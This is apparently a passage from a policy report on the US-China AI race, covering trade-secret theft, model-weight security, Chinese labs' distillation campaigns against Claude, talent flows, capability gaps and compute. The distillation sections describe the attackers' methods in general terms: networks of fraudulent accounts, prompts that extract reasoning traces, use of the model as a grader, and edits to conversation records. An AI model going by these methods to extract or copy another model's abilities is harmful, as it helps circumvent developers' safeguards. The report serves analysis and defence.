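
Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2025 expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that intent or knowledge, but let the theft convictions stand. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a Shanghai government talent program and to plans to help two state-controlled entities. The judge found the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal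 After IP Theft Trial*.

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding was also fined $2,500, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), or $25,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three related entities, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions law covers those who take part in or benefit from major thefts of trade secrets, so Washington could use it without proving that Beijing was involved.

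The case therefore suggests that AI companies are easy to steal from, but it is poor evidence that the Chinese government directs the thefts. Ding was careless and boastful, yet he had the files for more than a year and a half, and a trained spy would presumably have been harder to catch.

### Has China stolen a frontier model?

No theft of a frontier model's weights by China has been publicly established. The known cases at American AI companies involve other secrets or suspects. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read OpenAI employees' internal discussions of their technology in 2023, though the company believed the hacker was a private individual. OpenAI also said in 2024 that a group suspected of working from China had tried and failed to infect its employees' computers with malware sent by email. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of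 hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that prosecutors mentioned ties to Saudi Arabia, not China.

The absence of a known case of stolen weights is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a successful thief would keep quiet and the company might never find out. Chinese companies' behavior is better evidence. Anthropic says that Alibaba's AI lab used fake accounts to send its Claude models nearly 29 million questions. If Alibaba had a copy of Claude's weights, it could have generated the answers on its own servers. So Alibaba probably didn't have them, although a Chinese intelligence agency might hold stolen weights without sharing them with companies.

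### How secure are the laboratories?

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the most widely used scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and defines five security levels by the attackers that each should probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Example of the effort involved |
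|---|---|---|
| **1** | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| **2** | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| **3** | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| **4** | Leading states' routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| **5** | Leading states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

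China is one of the few countries that could mount an operation of the last kind, and a model close to superintelligence would surely justify one. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 and that companies would need government help to do so.

The companies disclose their defenses in general terms. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it had limited how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. It did not aim for a standard that would stop state programs that single out the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security scale and recommends its strictest protection for models that could automate AI research. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to keep some technology on isolated computers, check fingerprints at sensitive rooms and restrict which employees could discuss certain projects. In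 these disclosures, none of the companies claims it could withstand a top-priority operation by a major state.

Stronger security would slow the companies down, because researchers work faster when they can see each other's code and results. That openness is also how one Google employee got access to so much.

### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to each possible next word. For a single word, developers adjust the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

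loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × natural logarithm of student's probability)

The sum runs over all possible words. Suppose the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with probabilities of 90% for Canberra, 8% for Sydney and 2% for Melbourne, while the student gives 50%, 40% and 10%. The loss is about 0.74, and would fall to its minimum of about 0.38 if the student matched the teacher. The student learns both the answer and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

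Outsiders usually see only the teacher's answer, not the probabilities behind it, so they train the student to give that answer a high probability. The answer alone carries less information per word than the probabilities would, but a distiller can make up for this by asking more questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company believes Chinese laboratories did so.

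Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access from resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time, and when Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. The laboratories then wrote prompts for the skill they wanted, such as analyzing data, and sent tens of thousands of variations. DeepSeek also asked Claude to set out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, because a model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone.

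Finally, the developers train their own model on the collected text. They can also use the teacher model to grade answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria so that its own model could learn from the scores. This way, the student model can go beyond imitation, because it is learning from its own attempts.

Distillation transfers abilities but not weights, source code or the engineering skill to run a large training job. Distillers also can't copy a model that a company keeps to itself, but they can move quickly once a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A student model may also pick up an ability without the original's safeguards, such as refusals to help with cyberattacks.

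### Who is accused of distilling what

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. It accused DeepSeek again in February 2026, as The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* recounts. Later that month Anthropic published figures for three Chinese companies, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all:

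| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek** | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and replies on political topics that would pass Chinese censorship |
| **Moonshot** | More than 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| **MiniMax** | More than 13 million | Coding by AI agents and use of tools |

These figures average roughly 690 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might send Claude that many requests within weeks, so a single account in the network might not look suspicious. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking for coordinated timing, shared payment methods and repeated prompts across accounts. It traced some of the traffic to individual DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff.

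In June 2026 Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts between April and June to run the largest distillation campaign against Claude so far (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

American intelligence and security agencies made a broader accusation on September 8. They named the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation "the core" of their strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies said that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models, and that political leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also challenged DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million, which left out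 the cost of the distilled data. When DeepSeek published that figure, it said the figure covered only the final training run.

The companies have said much less than their government. Alibaba did not answer Global Times' request for comment on Anthropic's June accusation. In a September 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek said that its base model was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that the company had not included them deliberately. That might explain some resemblance to OpenAI's models, but not the fake accounts that Anthropic reported.

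China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless, described distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that the practice is common. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that distillation isn't legally theft of a model, because the distiller sees only answers that a legitimate customer could also get. But the use of false identities to get those answers may well break American law.

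American companies have commercial reasons to complain about cheaper rivals, and Anthropic also campaigns for export controls. But OpenAI, Google and three government agencies have reported similar activity, so there is little doubt that large campaigns took place. How much they improved Chinese models is much less certain.

Distillation may also have sent Chinese data to the United States. Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had misused their customers' data, passing some of it to Claude while collecting answers for training, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). If the allegation is true, Beijing has its own security reason to restrain distillation.

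### What Washington did about it

In a memo to federal agencies on April 23, 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly Chinese groups of industrial-scale distillation. He promised that the administration would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate defenses and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. A day earlier, a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to identify offenders publicly and let the president block their property. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* adds that the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments and sent a formal message to Beijing.

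No penalties followed. Collins (2026) reports in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the White House held back from putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping China's military and intelligence services, because it didn't want to raise tensions before one of Trump's meetings with Xi. By mid-October, the government had still not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Trump was preparing to meet Xi for much of this time, and the restraint resembles his willingness to trade away chip controls.

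The AI companies have acted more forcefully. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation with Claude, a trick that had helped distillers extract its reasoning, and separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones. Cooperation between companies is harder because, according to Just Security's article, lawyers worry that sharing information about attackers with competitors could break antitrust law. The government could remove much of that worry by publishing guidance, with little downside for anyone.

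### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

Technical studies show that distillation can work very well. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it trained a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, on examples that R1 had written. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same base model with reinforcement learning instead. Stanford researchers and colleagues found in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025) that training on just 1,000 well-chosen examples, with reasoning written by a Google model, could greatly improve a Qwen model's mathematics.

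Older findings are more pessimistic. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged these models about as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed that the models had mostly copied its style and gained little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The older and newer findings are compatible, because the base models of 2025 already contained much of the mathematics they needed and a few good examples taught them to use it, while the weaker models of 2023 had less knowledge to draw on.

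Good base models therefore matter a great deal, and distillers have to build their own. If, for illustration, each of the 16 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 base model on 14.8 trillion, about 460 times as many. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model like V3 once on the distilled text would take about 7 × 10²¹ operations, or a few hours on 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for training the base model.

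Training on Claude's answers takes few chips. Developers need chips mainly to build the base model and run reinforcement learning, and they would have to pay for both with or without Claude's help. This weakens Anthropic's argument that distillation at scale needs advanced chips and that limits on chips therefore also limit distillation.

DeepSeek has also shown that it can make progress on its own. It trained a version of its model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning, and the model's score on the same mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. OpenAI was hiding its own reasoning model's full chain of thought at the time, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have copied that reasoning. The base model may still have learned something from ChatGPT's answers on the web.

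Sokhansanj points out that, in Anthropic's figures, DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet it built some of China's strongest models. The comparison is suggestive but weak, because Anthropic counted only the Claude traffic it could trace, and the American agencies say DeepSeek also distilled Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models. Even a few exchanges can also be valuable if the teacher model is grading answers.

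The best test would be to cut off distillation, and something like that began in the autumn of 2026. Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones. So the company lost time but kept releasing models, though one source's account isn't enough to separate the effect of the safeguards from ordinary delays.

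On this evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese companies months of work on each model, especially in coding and tool use. It explains much less of their ability to train strong base models. The American agencies may have secret evidence for calling it the core of the companies' strategy, but a list of targets and methods doesn't measure how much the finished models improved. Kratsios himself has argued that abilities gained this way may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

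### Researchers who move

Much know-how has never been written down. An engineer who has watched three large training runs fail knows what to avoid in the fourth, and can legally take that general skill to another employer. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, enforces almost no contracts that bar people from joining a competitor.

So far the United States has gained more AI researchers than it has lost. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, studied researchers whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. About 47% had earned their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there. For the United States, the figures were 18% and 42%. Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States seem to stay. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found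 that 87 still did.

Some prominent researchers, though, have moved from American companies to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. A few such people may matter more than the averages suggest, because they know how a leading laboratory chooses its experiments. But their knowledge goes out of date within a year or two unless former colleagues keep them informed.

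DeepSeek shows that a Chinese laboratory can succeed without many American-trained researchers. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had any American experience. American training helped DeepSeek, but keeping every Chinese student out of the United States would not have prevented its success.

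American visa policy has wavered between protecting secrets and retaining talented people. Since 2020 the government has barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields, but Trump soon said Chinese students were welcome. That September he put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Each restriction may keep out a few spies, but it also encourages capable researchers to build their careers in China.

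Beijing also worries about losing people and secrets. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to its parent company. That October, China introduced its own visa for young foreign scientists and engineers. The travel limits suggest that Beijing thinks its researchers know things worth hiding. They also make it harder for scientists from the two countries to hold unofficial talks on AI safety like those in Venice and Shanghai.

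### What anyone can read or download

Published research is the easiest and most lawful way for know-how to reach China. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a public paper in 2017. American export controls generally don't cover published research, and a ban on reading it would be unenforceable.

American companies have also given away model weights. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, and Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted one of them for military use. Releasing weights openly is legal, even though RAND's security levels are meant to protect them. Companies usually keep their strongest models closed, however.

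Ideas also travel from China to the United States. In 2024 DeepSeek published an efficient method for reinforcement learning that American researchers soon adopted, and the American experiments in *s1* used a Chinese base model. Leading American companies now publish less about how they train their best models, while several Chinese companies still publish a lot. If that continues, published papers may help American developers more than Chinese ones, and stolen or distilled knowledge will account for more of what China gains.

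### What leakage does to each strategy

Leakage shortens the lead that entente depends on, but some routes shorten it more than others. Distillation works on models that are already on sale, so a company can protect its most advanced model by keeping it private, though it gives up the revenue from selling it. A theft of weights could eliminate a model's lead overnight, and the coalition would have to prevent one for the whole of the critical period. If, for illustration, the chance of such a theft were 5% each month, the chance of getting through two years without one would be about 29%. At 1% a month, it would be 79%.

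Deterrence benefits from some leakage, because a government can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. A spy who can copy design documents can probably also report that a dangerous training run is about to begin. Beijing learns much less from distillation, which exposes only what American companies have chosen to sell, and a bid for dominance would probably start with an unreleased model. If the laboratories reached RAND's security level 5, they would protect the entente's lead, but China would have to guess what was happening inside them and might assume the worst.

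Leakage may also make a rival less afraid of being left behind. A Chinese leader who expects to copy any American advance within six months has less reason to attack American data centers or to rush a risky model into use. In the game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, leakage lowers the payoff for racing because the winner has to share the gains. That helps the treaty strategy by making an American lead less valuable and so easier to give up. But repeated theft makes American officials less willing to trust Beijing with inspections, and inspectors would have to find the copied models too.

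The reassurance would disappear if AI began to improve itself very fast. If an intelligence recursion compressed ten years of progress into one, a rival six months behind would be five years behind by today's standards, and a model copied in January could be obsolete by March. Beijing may start to worry well before that. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times. If American safeguards against distillation keep improving at the same time, China will have more reason to fear that it can't catch up.

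## How far behind the United States is China in AI?

In late 2026, the best Chinese models that outsiders could test were roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. China was much further behind in hardware. The United States had received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, and Huawei was producing less than 4% as much as Nvidia. Whether the entente strategy has the lead it needs depends on which of these gaps matters more.

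### Months between comparable models

The usual way to measure the gap is to find when an American model first reached a Chinese model's test score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. As of December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since scored 368.

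The 93-day lag depends on the end date chosen. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, and released the weights on November 4, after 64 days. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release, so a figure from launch day makes China look closer than it usually is.

American scores also rise in jumps, as new models are released. Raschka measures the lag from the first American model that scored at least as high as Kimi. This tends to understate the lag, because steady progress would have reached that score somewhat earlier. Counting from the last American model that scored lower than Kimi would overstate it. The blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each side's scores and compare the curves, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

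Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every frontier model in that time was American. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by four months since January.

The lag of open-weight models is an imperfect measure of China's lag, because American companies release open-weight models too and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, further than Kimi. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights and said it rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. If Alibaba is right, China is closer to the United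 States than Kimi's score suggests.

American companies also hold models back. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap between the two countries' unreleased models is larger than the gap between their released ones.

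The gap also reopens with each American release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index on September 1. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was stronger than September's best open model, was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). But Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that Kimi had outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder on that index at its launch, so the American lead is really the lead of two or three companies.

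### What government testers found

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, or accidentally train it on the answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore runs its own evaluations, some with tests it keeps private. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, as similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, which put it six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

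CAISI puts models on a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with even odds on some task would go from a 50% chance to about 91%. The combined score hides how much the gap varies from test to test:

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High school competition mathematics** | Yes | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
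| **Graduate-level science** | Yes | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| **Fixing reported software bugs** | Yes | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 |
| **Building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine** | Yes | 21.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 |
| **Rewriting programs in another language** | No | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 |

The gap is widest on the private test, which could be because GLM-5.2 was tuned to public ones. But the gap is also wide on the public hacking test, so tuning can't be the whole explanation. Both models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can't show whether one is better.

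Percentages are nearly useless for measuring China's gap with the United States because they vary so much from test to test. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's AI Index had already put it at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). CAISI's results could put GLM-5.2 either 1% or 47% behind GPT-5.5, depending on the test.

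CAISI isn't a neutral party. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (meaning AI in general), and NIST, its parent agency, lists ensuring American dominance of international standards among its tasks. CAISI's testers took some care to be fair, first reproducing some of Z.ai's own scores and running GLM-5.2 with the developer's recommended settings. The age of the GLM-5.2 assessment is a larger problem, since it was still the newest one NIST listed in late November.

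A model can be only a few months behind on average and still lack some ability completely. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which would let an attacker take it over. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps had given little reason to expect a month earlier. These were preliminary results on a few tests, with the American models' system-level safeguards turned off.

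### Computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. Epoch AI also estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch thinks made up about a third of China's computing power. Including them would raise the share to perhaps 7.5%.

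Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's value in H100-equivalents as its top speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The H20 counts as only 0.15 despite its fast memory, so the measure probably understates how well Chinese companies can run finished models.

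Rented chips are another omission. ServerNews, a Russian site citing the South China Morning Post, put Chinese access to foreign cloud computing at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million in total at the end of 2025. The forecast came out three weeks before the United States restricted such rentals and may now be much too high.

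Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that this is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. They expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

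Even so, at half its top speed, Horinger could in theory repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3, one of the best open models of 2024, in about ten hours. China has enough chips for a few large training runs. A shortage is more of a problem for the hundreds of experiments that come before a large run and for serving millions of customers afterwards.

China has enough electricity for more AI computing. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the United States, only 2.3 times as much. These totals include ordinary data centers as well as AI ones. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that China's power construction could help narrow the AI gap. That seems right if China can get the chips, but the spare power would help much less without them.

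### Can Huawei make up the difference?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker.

Huawei's chips are expected to improve a lot by 2030 but not to catch up with Nvidia's. Huawei's immediate problem is a shortage of the fast memory stacked beside each processor, which Washington has restricted since December 2024. Epoch AI forecasts that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would put Huawei's computing output at about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would still reach about 11%.

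This forecast could underestimate China. It covers Huawei but not its Chinese competitors, and Huawei has already brought parts of its schedule forward. Huawei plans to work around its outdated manufacturing by stacking circuits on top of each other, but the first AI chip built that way is not due until 2030.

### What DeepSeek's 2025 release showed

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, matched a level OpenAI had reached only 130 days earlier, by Raschka's count. Within a week, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Many commentators concluded that American chip controls had failed.

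R1 showed that a small Chinese company could get close to the frontier with far fewer chips than its American rivals had. But DeepSeek used American chips, training V3, R1's base model, in about two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's cut-down H800s. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own software to get around that. So R1 was good evidence that the 2022 rules had limited the wrong thing. It provided little evidence about the stricter rules of October 2023, which did not affect chips DeepSeek already had.

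The following months were less encouraging for China. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that the gap between open and closed models had been smallest around the time of R1. When it was published, open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted in May 2025 that China would probably match American models that year, but by Epoch's measure it didn't.

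### Did the controls slow China or speed up its own industry?

The best evidence that export controls slowed China's AI development is that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's delayed the training of its next model, as SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in 2025. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as full of bugs and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for several more years. CFR, an American think tank, warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Going by Epoch's estimate of what China had, those chips would also have more than doubled its computing power.

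People who think the controls backfired can point to the customers Huawei gained because of them. Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and train some, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines in detail. SemiAnalysis also notes that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to get more out of each chip.

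Both sides are probably right, because Washington controls two things. Its limits on selling finished chips give Huawei a protected market, while its limits on memory and manufacturing equipment restrict how much Huawei can sell there. A government that wanted only to slow China would therefore be strictest about memory and equipment, but Washington has argued mostly about two finished chips, Nvidia's H20 and H200. The controls also cannot be credited with creating China's chip industry, since Huawei was designing AI chips before they began.

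### Who uses AI more?

Revenue is one rough guide to how much an economy gets out of AI, which test scores and chips don't measure. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

That figure makes Chinese use look smaller than it is. Chinese companies charge less, give many models away, and earn some of their AI revenue indirectly through advertising and cloud services. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Beijing's AI Plus plan sets targets for adoption, not sales, so a factory running a free model counts as a success for Beijing but adds nothing to Epoch's total. RAND argued in 2025 that the country with more chips can put AI to work in more places, regardless of who has the better model. This is plausible, but nobody has yet produced a good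 comparison of how much AI has added to each economy.

### American companies that rely on Chinese models

Much of the use of Chinese models is in the United States. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* gives their examples: Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

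The alternatives to Kimi K3.1 Pro are less capable or more expensive. By Raschka's figures, a company that replaced it with Amazon's Ergo would be using a model about three months behind in ability. Mozilla found in September that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model.

China has begun to assert some control over this supply. On October 16 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology could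 still be exported freely. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that, until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

This gives Beijing far less leverage than rare earths do. A car factory has to stop if it runs out of rare-earth magnets, but an American company that has downloaded Kimi's weights can keep running them on American servers, whatever Beijing decides. A cutoff would only deny the company the next version. The old model would gradually fall behind, and the company could switch to an American one in the meantime.

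### Is a seven-month lead decisive?

The evaluator METR measures AI by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. A lag in months can then be turned into a ratio of task lengths:

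ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

For Epoch's average of seven months, the ratio is 2^(7 ÷ 3.6), or about 3.9. The best public models in November could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so a model seven months behind would manage about seven:

| Lag | Ratio | Task length for the follower |
|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| **6 months** | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| **7 months** | 3.9 | 7 hours |
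| **8 months** | 4.7 | 5.8 hours |

If AI progress speeds up, China could stay the same number of months behind the United States and still fall further behind in what its models can do. Mozilla found that open models lagged the leading models by 4.4 months. With task lengths doubling every 5.5 months, that meant the leading models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. At METR's newer, faster rate, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long.

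A ratio of 3.9 is a large commercial advantage, but it probably would not let one nuclear power dictate terms to another, because people can often divide a 27-hour task into shorter ones and armies take years to adopt new tools. The exception would be a task that only the leader can do. The gap between 0 and 20 successes in 41 in the British and American hacking tests would matter a great deal in a real conflict, at least for the few months until the follower's next model.

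Automating AI research would make a seven-month lag matter more. Suppose an American company automated its research and tripled its rate of progress, and a Chinese company did the same seven months later. By then the American company would have made as much progress as it used to make in 21 months, and the ratio would be 2^(21 ÷ 3.6), or about 57. If the American company had also kept its best model private for three months, outsiders would have seen little of this progress.

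Tripling is only an assumption, and it is also where the gap in chips would matter most. AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to carry out experiments, so a country with seven times as much could probably speed up its research more. Chinese companies still intend to use AI to speed up their research. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai (Zhipu) wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

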